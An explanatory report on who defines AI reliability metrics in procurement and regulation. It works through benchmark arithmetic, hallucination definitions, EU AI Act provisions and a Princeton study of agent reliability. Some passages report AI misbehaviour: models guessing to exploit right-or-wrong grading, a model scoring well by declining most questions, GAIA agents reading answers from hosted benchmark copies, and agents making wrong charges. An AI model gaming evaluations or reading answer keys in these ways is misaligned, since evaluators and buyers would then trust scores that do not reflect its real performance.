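# Who Defines Reliability Metrics in AI Procurement and Regulation

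## What has to be settled before "95% accurate" means anything?

Governments buy artificial intelligence systems that screen benefit claims, read scans or answer the public's questions, and they write rules for the companies that sell such systems. Officials want evidence that a system works, and they usually get it as a number, such as "95% accurate". A metric is the rule that turns test results into that number. Laws, standards and government contracts often require AI to be accurate, robust, reliable or truthful without naming the metric, and whoever chooses it can decide whether a given system passes.

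The words "reliable", "robust" and "accurate" overlap in meaning. To an engineer, a reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and a robust one keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change. Lawyers and salespeople use both words more loosely. In testing, "accuracy" means only the share of correct answers, but EU law gives it a wider meaning.

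In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US government's measurement agency, described consistent practices for measuring AI as "only beginning to emerge" when it asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on draft guidance.

### Five choices behind one figure

Anyone who reports a reliability figure has made five choices, whether or not they wrote them down: which property to measure, which metric to use, which cases to test, how to run the test, and what score is good enough. *Best Practice*, 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the first four. The network's members are nine countries and the EU, and the guidance is for outside testers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. It excludes the interpretation of results, which leaves the fifth choice to others.

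The property is what the number measures. The network advises testers to define it precisely before testing, because the definition limits what anyone can conclude from the results. A buyer can take a good score on graduate-level science questions as evidence that a model answers such questions well, but not that it can do laboratory work. Some properties have competing definitions. For example, testers who count hallucinations (false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact) disagree about what to check the statements against.

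Several metrics can usually measure the same property. The network gives the example of hiring software, where a firm worried about missing strong candidates needs a different metric from a firm that mainly wants to screen out weak ones.

The test set is the collection of cases on which testers measure the system. According to ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), a specification from the two main international standards organisations, test data should represent the intended use, and no test case may also appear in the data that trained the model. To illustrate the second rule, the specification describes a model trained to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers, with several recordings of each person. If the same person appears in both the training data and the test set, even in different recordings, the model can score well by recognising the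 voice, which won't help it classify new speakers.

The evaluation protocol covers how testers run the test, including the wording of the prompts, the model's settings, the number of attempts, and who or what grades the output. These choices can change a score substantially. For example, if a language model answers each question correctly 70% of the time and testers ask every question three times, they would report 70% by averaging over the attempts, about 78% by accepting the majority answer, and about 97% by counting a question as solved when any attempt succeeds, a method called pass@3. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and the questions equally hard. Only pass@3 would put this model above a 95% threshold.

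The same model may have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it, so the network wants testers to record which host they used. It also warns against adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, which it calls "one of the most common and consequential mistakes." Its rule of thumb is to tune prompts on 70 to 80% of the questions and keep the rest unseen until the end.

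The pass mark is the value a system must reach for someone to accept it. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, declined to set one in its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). In its view, no universal baseline can work because a medical diagnosis tool needs a different level of accuracy from a general customer enquiry service. Each organisation has to set its own.

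### The same software at 99%, 95.9%, 90% and 18.4%

A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 grant applications, 100 of them fraudulent. Two vendors offer software to find the frauds. System A flags nothing. System B catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly flags 400 honest applicants.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught (of 100) | 0 | 90 |
| Honest applicants flagged (of 9,900) | 0 | 400 |
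| Accuracy: correct decisions ÷ all decisions | 99% | 95.9% |
| Recall: frauds caught ÷ all frauds | 0% | 90% |
| Precision: frauds caught ÷ all flags | none | 18.4% |
| False positive rate: honest applicants flagged ÷ all honest applicants | 0% | 4.0% |

System B makes 9,590 correct decisions (90 about frauds and 9,500 about honest people), so its accuracy is 95.9%. Its precision is 90 out of 490. System A's precision is undefined because it raises no flags, which makes the formula zero divided by zero.

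When positive cases are rare, software that never flags anything can score higher on accuracy than software that finds some of them. Google's teaching material for developers gives the example of a model that always answers "negative" when one case in a hundred is positive, and so scores 99% "despite being useless". ISO/IEC also cautions that accuracy alone can mislead when one class dominates the data. Fraud, serious disease and security threats are all rare among the cases that officials screen, so the problem applies to much of what governments buy.

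Which figure the agency should ask for depends on what happens after the software flags a file. If a caseworker reads every flagged file, recall matters most, because a fraud that the software misses goes through unread. System B would flag 490 files and would miss ten frauds. Whether it is worth using depends on costs and savings that the test doesn't measure. If reading a file costs *c* and stopping a fraud saves *s*, the system pays for itself when 90*s* is greater than 490*c*, that is, when stopping one fraud saves more than about 5.4 times the cost of reading a file. The 5.4 is one divided by the precision.

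An agency that freezes payment as soon as the software raises a flag should worry about precision instead. Of the 490 people whose payments stop, 400 (82%) did nothing wrong. A vendor could truthfully report the same 400 errors as a 4% false positive rate, which sounds much milder because it is a share of all 9,900 honest applicants.

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed fraud and a wrongly accused applicant. That suits the vendor of System A, but probably few buyers, if any, consider the two errors equally bad.

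System B's figures also depend on its settings. Systems of this kind typically give each application a score and flag everything above a threshold, which the user can change. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms and increase misses. Suppose that at a higher threshold System B catches 60 frauds and flags 60 honest applicants. Its precision rises to 50%, its recall falls to 60%, and its accuracy becomes 99%, the same as System A's.

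The make-up of the test set matters as much. Suppose the vendor tests System B, at its original setting, on 5,000 frauds and 5,000 honest applications, a convenient mixture for a laboratory. System B still catches 90% of frauds and flags 4.0% of honest people, but its precision jumps from 18.4% to 95.7% because half the applications are now fraudulent. Its accuracy slips to 93%, and System A's falls to 50%. An agency that read "96% precision" in a brochure and then switched the system on would find that about four flags in five were wrong.

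The number of frauds in the test also matters. If a system catches 90 of 100 frauds, its recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well) of about 83% to 94%. If it catches nine of ten, its recall is still 90%, but the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. This is why the network asks testers to report uncertainty alongside the score.

The pass mark also has to be settled. An agency that requires 97% accuracy buys System A and rejects System B, while one that requires 85% recall does the reverse.

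### Who can make the choices

Six kinds of party have some say, and their powers are very uneven.

- Legislators name the property and attach legal consequences to it. Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on AI, high-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", as the European Commission's online edition of *Article 15* has it. High-risk systems are those in uses, such as hiring or biometric identification, for which the Act lays down detailed requirements. The article contains no figure.
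- Standards bodies write the definitions and test methods that everyone else borrows. Their documents bind nobody until a law or a contract refers to them. They also age: the successor to the 2022 specification, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), reached the stage of a registered draft on 29 May 2026. Free-text answers from a language model are not among the tasks in its title.
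- Regulators check what vendors have done, and some can write the missing detail themselves. Under Article 41 in the European Commission's edition, the Commission may, on certain conditions, adopt "common specifications" for the Act's requirements.
- Buyers can fix all five choices for a single purchase, because they can refuse to pay. They need enough expertise to know what to ask for.
- Vendors choose whatever the others leave open, and they usually run the first tests. The Act obliges a provider (its word for the party that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name) to declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The provider also describes the target. Article 3 in the European Commission's edition defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the intended purpose is the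 use that the provider specifies in its own instructions, sales material and technical documents.
- Outside testers choose cases and protocols as far as their client and the vendor's access allow. Their power lies in evidence: they can contradict a vendor's figure, but in most settings they cannot stop a sale.

### Four terms from law and purchasing

In European Union law, a standard is a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A harmonised standard is a European standard requested by the European Commission to support a particular EU law. According to the European Ombudsman, EU lawmakers began in 1985 to limit legislation to essential requirements and leave technical detail to standards. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for drafting the harmonised standards for the AI Act. In its *General FAQ* on AI standards, as it stood in May 2026, the Commission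 expected the first of these during 2026, followed by a Commission review.

Companies follow voluntary standards because of the presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the Act, once the Commission has listed a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, but no others. Authorities then have to prove otherwise. If the standard tells vendors to choose and justify a metric but sets no required value, a vendor that does so could claim the presumption with a mediocre score.

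A conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, providers do the assessment themselves. The European Commission's edition of the Act does not include the 2026 amendments. Under Article 43 in that edition, only biometric systems on the list may need a notified body (an outside assessor that national authorities have approved), chiefly where the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, goes through the procedures for those products.

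Vendors do not yet have to meet these high-risk requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because standards were late.

A procurement clause is a term in a government's purchase contract or call for bids, and it can take effect as soon as both sides sign. One clause might say only that "the system shall be accurate." Another might require the system to catch at least 85% of frauds and flag no more than 3% of honest applicants when the agency's auditors test it on 10,000 of the agency's own past applications, which the vendor has never seen, with the settings that will apply in daily use. System B could pass the first clause with its 95.9% accuracy, but it would fail the second because it flags 4% of honest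 applicants.

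## How much does the definition of hallucination change the score?

A contract clause for a chatbot is harder to write than one for fraud-detection software, because the parties first have to agree on what counts as an error. Suppose a benefits office gives its chatbot a leaflet listing a weekly payment of €90, which parliament has since raised to €95. An answer of €95 contradicts the leaflet but is legally correct, while an answer of €90 matches the leaflet but misinforms the claimant. A chatbot with no leaflet might guess €95 and be right by luck. Which of these answers counts as a hallucination depends on whether testers check them against the document, the facts, or what the model can be said to know.

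### What testers check the answer against

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the input document does not support, even a true one. They call a statement that contradicts the document an intrinsic hallucination, and one that the document can neither confirm nor refute an extrinsic hallucination.

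Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, "hallucination" came to mean a false statement about the world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this sense, for plausible falsehoods. Testers who adopt this definition need an answer key they trust, which is easy to write for a date of birth and much harder for a disputed point of law.

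Two kinds of definition refer to the model's own knowledge. Some researchers compare the output with the model's training data. By that standard, a chatbot that repeats a repealed rule from its training data has not hallucinated, even though the claimant still gets a wrong answer. Others ask whether the model answered when it should have said it did not know. Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

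NIST prefers the word "confabulation". Its 2024 profile of generative AI risks applies the term to false content that a system presents with confidence, and to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier statements in the same conversation. This definition covers errors about the world and errors about a document, but it doesn't include a formula, so two testers could both measure confabulation and get very different numbers.

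Liu and colleagues propose one definition to cover all these uses. The tester must state what counts as true (a document, a database, the rules of a simulated world), how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output is a hallucination if at least one checkable claim in it is false by that reference. In the benefits example, the rule about conflicts determines which answer is a hallucination. It is "€95" if the office declares that the leaflet overrides other sources, and "€90" if current law overrides the leaflet.

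The proposal requires testers to record their choice but leaves it up to them. It would also change some verdicts, because it labels a claim "unknown" if the reference neither confirms nor contradicts it, whereas the rule from summarisation research counts that claim as a hallucination. A single false claim also makes the whole answer count as a hallucination, so long answers do worse than short ones. If 1% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a tester could honestly report either figure.

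The choice of reference can also change how models rank. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published FACTS, a set of tests that score models separately on using a supplied document, recalling facts from memory, searching the web and describing images. Its own Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Gemini 3 Pro on the document test, 69.6% to 69.0%, but trailed it on memory, 55.8% to 76.4%. A contract that requires "truthful" answers does not specify which of these tests matters.

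### One set of answers, several scores

Even when testers agree to check answers against real-world facts, they can add up the results in several ways. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, reports results in three of these ways for its benchmark AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which models answer short factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without documents or web search. The instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than answering incorrectly. Another AI model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the correct heating value for a type of coke is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

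Take two hypothetical models that each face 1,000 questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 250 | 470 |
| Wrong | 210 | 191 |
| Partly right, or declined | 540 | 339 |
| Accuracy: right ÷ all questions | 25% | 47% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined) | 28% | 36% |
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 21% | 19% |
| Net score: 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | 4 | 28 |

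Model X has a lower hallucination rate than Model Y but gives more wrong answers. The rate is calculated over only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, which is 750 questions for Model X and 530 for Model Y. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by one minus its accuracy. The model with the lower hallucination rate therefore gives more wrong answers whenever its accuracy is low enough to outweigh its lower rate.

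The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Model Y learns the answers to 100 questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes. It now has 570 right and the same 191 wrong, but its hallucination rate rises from 36% to 44% because fewer questions remain in the denominator.

The score can also depend heavily on how leniently a grader treats partly right answers, which count in the denominator of the rate but not in the numerator. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, 100 partly right and 100 wrong, and declines 200, its rate is 25%, or 100 of the 400 questions it didn't get fully right. A grader who marked all the partly right answers wrong, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8, would put the rate at 50%.

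The reversal has happened with real models. In the results of Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 at its high setting had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on the net score in November 2025 with a hallucination rate of 88%. Its accuracy was 54%, so it answered only about 40% of questions wrongly. A reader who saw only the hallucination rates would have picked GPT-5 as the safer model.

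The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* misstated the formula. It defined the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers" and then reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Under that definition, the right and wrong answers would add up to 142%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, currently has a different leader on each metric. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the net score and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the hallucination rate.

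| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | about 59% | at most about 49% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% | 4% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 | at most 46 |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | about 22% | about 5% | at most about 4% |

The figures with "about" or "at most" were calculated from the rounded ones that Artificial Analysis published. Fable's share of wrong answers, for example, is its accuracy minus its net score, and Argon's upper limits follow from its absence from the top three on the net score. The hallucination rate and the share of wrong answers rank these three models in the same order, so the reversal between Model X and Model Y does not occur here. However, the model that gives the most right answers is not among those that make the fewest errors, so vendors of either kind of model could advertise a first place.

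Different models have continued to lead on different metrics through a year of new releases. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported launch results in which xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, Claude 4.5 Haiku the lowest hallucination rate and Claude 4.1 Opus the highest net score. In an earlier set of 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 led on accuracy, Grok 4.20 on hallucination rate and Gemini 3.1 Pro on net score.

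Scores from different versions of the benchmark can't be safely compared, because most models score lower on the new version without having got worse. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the original. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. It also uses a different grading model from the one Jackson and colleagues chose.

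### Faithfulness to a document

None of these figures measure whether the benefits office's chatbot sticks to the leaflet. To measure that, testers give a model documents to summarise and usually report the share of summaries with at least one unsupported statement. These rates tend to be far lower. In 2025, The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reported that rate for the small Google model, based on the company Vectara's summarisation ranking. The Decoder reported that the model's successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience.

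Both figures are called a "hallucination rate", but they measure different things. The first is a share of all summaries, most of which a competent model gets right when given the source text. The second is a share of only the difficult questions that a model failed to answer correctly from memory. A vendor can truthfully advertise either. The summary test is more relevant to a chatbot that answers from official leaflets, though it would not detect that a leaflet is out of date.

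A tester can also deny all credit for a hallucination. In a set of 120 legal tasks that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, three AI judges check each piece of work against the source documents. Work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. That resembles how a law firm would treat an invented precedent. The judges decide which errors are material, so they in effect apply their own definition of hallucination.

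### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of scoring models helps hallucinations persist. Their paper covers the two stages of training separately.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's mathematics implies that the model at this stage will get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model would make errors even if the text contained none.

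Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, and compare versions on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contained a hallucination.

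Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to announce the penalty in the question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The formula makes *t* the break-even point. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering earns on average

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% gives 3, and a threshold of 90% gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip: a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.) Some school examinations have worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

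AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1. If the answers in the table above stayed the same, Claude Fable 5.1 would beat Gemini 4 Carbon at any penalty below about 0.5. With a penalty of 3, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. With a penalty of 9, Fable would fall to roughly −130, and Carbon would still be above zero.

In practice the answers would probably change, because a model told about a penalty of 9 might decline more often. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated. Without one, they argue, each model makes its own trade-off between answering and abstaining, and no model is best for everyone. According to Jackson and colleagues, the AA-Omniscience instructions call for confidence without giving a number, so some of the gap between Fable and Carbon may reflect different interpretations of "confident".

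The argument shows which behaviour scores best under a given grading rule, but it does not measure how much of any model's guessing comes from benchmarks. The paper does not test whether a model trained under the new rule hallucinates less. It also acknowledges that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is. Still, the arithmetic of right-or-wrong grading is hard to dispute, and it applies to a government tender as much as to a public ranking, so a buyer who awards the contract on accuracy alone favours the bidder whose model never says "I don't know".

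### Can a model score well by refusing to answer?

Penalizing wrong answers can instead reward models for declining to answer. A model that declines every question makes no errors, so its hallucination rate is zero. Its net score is also zero, which Jackson and colleagues pointed out would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They considered this case rare in practice, since even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

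A more extreme case came in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that MiniCPM5-2B, a very small model, attempted only 29% of the questions. It answered 8% of all the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 22%. On the same version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% correctly and had a net score of 43, which implies that it answered 24% incorrectly and had a hallucination rate of about 73%. MiniCPM5-2B's hallucination rate is far lower, but about 70% of the answers it gave were wrong, against roughly a quarter of Fable's.

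An even smaller relative, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on that version, 1%. It declines most questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) praised its "honest posture". The praise is reasonable, since a small model that declines questions it can't answer does less harm than one that makes up answers, but a model that answers so few would be no use to a benefits office.

So the objection holds against the hallucination rate on its own. The net score is less vulnerable to it, at least at the top of the table, where a model that answered nothing would now be 54 points behind the leader. Lower down, declining to answer can still improve a model's rank. MiniCPM5-2B scored −12, while Qwen3.5 9B, a larger model that attempted far more questions and got twice as many right, scored −53. Whether that order is fair depends on whether a wrong answer should cancel out a right one.

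Artificial Analysis also includes the results in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10 points out of 100 and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) counts for 5. A model that refused every question would get 5 points from these two measures, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

Reporting both the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share that it answers wrongly prevents most of this gaming. Refusing questions lowers the share of wrong answers, but refusing too many also lowers the share of correct ones. To decide how to weigh the two figures, buyers need to know what happens to a question that the chatbot declines. In many offices, it goes to a member of staff.

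Suppose a referral to staff costs the office *d* and a wrong answer costs it *w*, including the appeals, repayments and complaints that follow. If partly right answers are also referred, then for every 100 questions like those in AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 would cost about 22*w* + 10*d* and Gemini 4 Carbon about 5*w* + 36*d*. Carbon is cheaper if a wrong answer costs more than about one and a half times as much as a referral. That is probably true for most benefits questions. It may not be true for a tool that suggests search terms to a librarian, in which case Fable is the better buy despite its far higher hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues thought it impractical for a general benchmark to base its penalty on real-world harm, because the harm varies with the task and the users. A single office has one task and records of its own past mistakes, so it can at least estimate the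 harm.

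## Can an accurate system be unreliable?

Besides a chatbot, the benefits office might buy an AI agent, a language model connected to software tools that let it change a claimant's address or issue a payment. Vendors usually describe an agent by its success rate, the share of test tasks it completes correctly. An agent with a 70% success rate might get an address change right on Monday and the same change wrong on Tuesday, or it might handle address changes perfectly and always fail at something else.

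Engineers use "reliability" for qualities that the success rate doesn't measure. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a voluntary framework that the agency is now revising, takes its definitions from the vocabulary ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022). These include the engineers' definitions given earlier, in which reliability means working without failure for a stated time in stated conditions and robustness means keeping up performance when conditions change. Accuracy means how close results are to the true values, or to values accepted as true.

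A tester can estimate accuracy by running each task once. Measuring reliability requires repeated or prolonged use, and measuring robustness requires at least two sets of conditions. The definitions don't specify the length of use, the conditions or what counts as failure, so someone else has to. *Reliability*, an entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), allows a number of uses to replace the period of time for work that comes in separate jobs.

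ISO/IEC also has a looser definition, which doesn't mention time or conditions. Its AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines reliability as a "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", as India's standards body, BIS, points out. A vendor that promises reliability "as defined by ISO/IEC" could therefore mean either definition.

### Two agents with a 70% success rate

Suppose a steady agent always completes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the other 30%, while an erratic agent has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at any task.

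| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of completing a given task five times running | 100% for seven tasks in ten, 0% for the rest | 16.8% for every task |
| Tasks completed at least once in five attempts | 70% | 99.8% |
| Tasks whose result differs between two runs | 0% | 42% |

Testers call the share of tasks on which all five attempts succeed pass^5. The steady agent scores 70% on this metric, and the erratic agent scores 16.8%, which is 0.7 multiplied by itself five times. Pass@5 requires only one success in five attempts, and on that metric the erratic agent scores 99.8% and the steady agent 70%. Either vendor could pick a metric that puts its own agent far ahead.

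If the steady agent's failures share a recognisable feature, such as a foreign address, the office can send those cases to staff and let the agent do the rest. Running a failed task again doesn't help, because the agent will fail it again.

The erratic agent has no bad cases to remove, but running it more than once helps. If a quick check shows whether an attempt worked, the office can retry after a failure, and up to three attempts bring the success rate to 97%, as in the earlier pass@3 example. Without a check, it can run the agent five times and take the majority result, which is right 83.7% of the time. Voting works only if the office can hold back the result until all five runs finish, because an action such as a payment is hard to reverse. Otherwise someone has to check every case, which is worthwhile only if checking is quicker than doing the work.

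A buyer can tell the steady agent from the erratic one by running each test task twice. Across 50 tasks, the steady agent's two results would always match, while the erratic agent's would differ on about 21.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes repeated runs of 50 tasks, in which results varied on 18% of tasks with GPT-Sol and 46% with Sonnet. Gains on some tasks offset losses on others, so the average barely moved.

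### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton set out to measure reliability separately from success in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15, the newest from May 2026. They tested the models on GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web searches and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. Their twelve metrics fall into four groups, which they drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

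The researchers measured consistency by running each task five times and comparing the outcomes, the types of action the agent took, the order of those actions, and the resources it used, such as time and money. For outcomes, a task's score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all the runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, which matters if, for example, an agent sometimes charges a card before checking the stock. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

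According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the first version of the outcome formula gave zero to any task on which the five runs were not unanimous, and it was corrected after four readers spotted the mistake. The erratic agent would have scored about 0.17 on average under the old formula and scores about 0.33 under the new one, with no change in its behaviour. Even the new score is too high, because with only five runs some tasks look steadier than they are. The true value is 0.16.

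Robustness has three metrics, each a success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate and capped at 1. The researchers made tools fail, changed data formats and field names, and reworded the instructions to include typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Most models performed well under the first two changes. Rewording lowered some models' scores sharply, especially on GAIA.

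The good scores for tool failures may partly reflect a mild test. The researchers set a fault rate of 20%, but in their published pseudocode the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, so only about 2% of calls would end in failure. *Claw-Eval* (2026) used a harsher test in which up to 60% of calls failed or were slow. The share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share they completed all three times fell sharply.

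Predictability is an agent's ability to recognize when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent for its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration compares that confidence with actual success, so an agent should succeed on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination is the chance that a success got a higher rating than a failure. The Brier score is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and result.

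An erratic agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone choose which cases to check. Its Brier score is 0.79, while a consistent agent that correctly predicted which tasks it would fail could score 1. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence ratings separate successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA.

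To assess safety, another AI model, GPT-4o, searched the transcripts for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check. One metric is the share of tasks with no violations, and the other is how serious the violations are. Recent models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench, which would concern a benefits office.

### When the answer key is wrong

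A benchmark's creators also decide which answers count as right, and they make mistakes. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results.

An answer key that rejects correct answers makes a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and gets 90 right. If the key rejects the correct answer on 20 of those tasks, and the agent got 18 of the 20 right, its measured success rate drops to 72% and its calibration score falls from 1.00 to 0.82. Its consistency score need not fall, because the key rejects the same answers on every run.

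For almost all agents, predictability and safety were better on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the researchers warned that these errors can distort reliability metrics more than accuracy. The example does not support that comparison, because both figures fall by 18 points. The final paper reports that accuracy also rose significantly on the clean tasks, but the warning about calibration still holds.

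The GAIA tests had a different problem, because agents could access the answers. Some went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark, and the answers were also in a file the agents could open. For the final version, the team closed these routes and added a missing component whose absence had made agents fail every task involving an Excel file.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

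The study's main finding is that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. Safety is reported separately so that the average can't hide a rare disaster. In the tracker, accuracy runs from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, but overall reliability runs only from 0.69 to 0.87. The range is narrow partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the score, was already between 0.84 and 0.99 and had little room to rise. An agent can also score well on consistency by failing the same tasks every time, and the least accurate agent, at 17%, has the fifth-best outcome consistency.

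Consistency alone still supports the finding. The three agents with accuracy below 30% have consistency scores of 0.72 to 0.76, and the four with accuracy above 74% have scores of 0.77 to 0.84. Accuracy is roughly three times as high in the second group, but consistency is higher by less than a tenth of the scale.

A buyer might also disagree with the choice of equal weights. A reviewer on PREreview, a preprint review site, objected that a bank would care far more about harm than about varying costs, and that the researchers gave no guidance on setting weights. The tracker's top agent overall is not the most consistent. The most accurate agent ranks third overall but has the mildest violations, so it might suit an office that pays out money.

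The reviewer also noted that neither benchmark represents fields such as healthcare or law, that the wording of a prompt can sway an agent's stated confidence, and that nobody had established how well the AI judge rates harm. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and say other scaffolds might give quite different results. In their comment to NIST, they called the findings preliminary.

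They also do not measure reliability in the strict engineering sense, which is the probability of working without failure for a stated period. That would require an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed conditions, and they think agents have none of these yet. A reliability of 0.87 quoted from the tracker therefore does not mean that a vendor's agent works 87% of the time.

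Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *New Paper*, their summary for general readers, that reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, but they think high-stakes work without supervision would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. If failures are random, the arithmetic supports them. An agent with a 99% success rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. That chance rises to 90% at a success rate of 99.9%, and to 99.9% at 99.999%. They also acknowledge that reliability could be improving quickly even if accuracy is improving faster. Extending their results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years, though they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last.

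### Do newer models change the picture?

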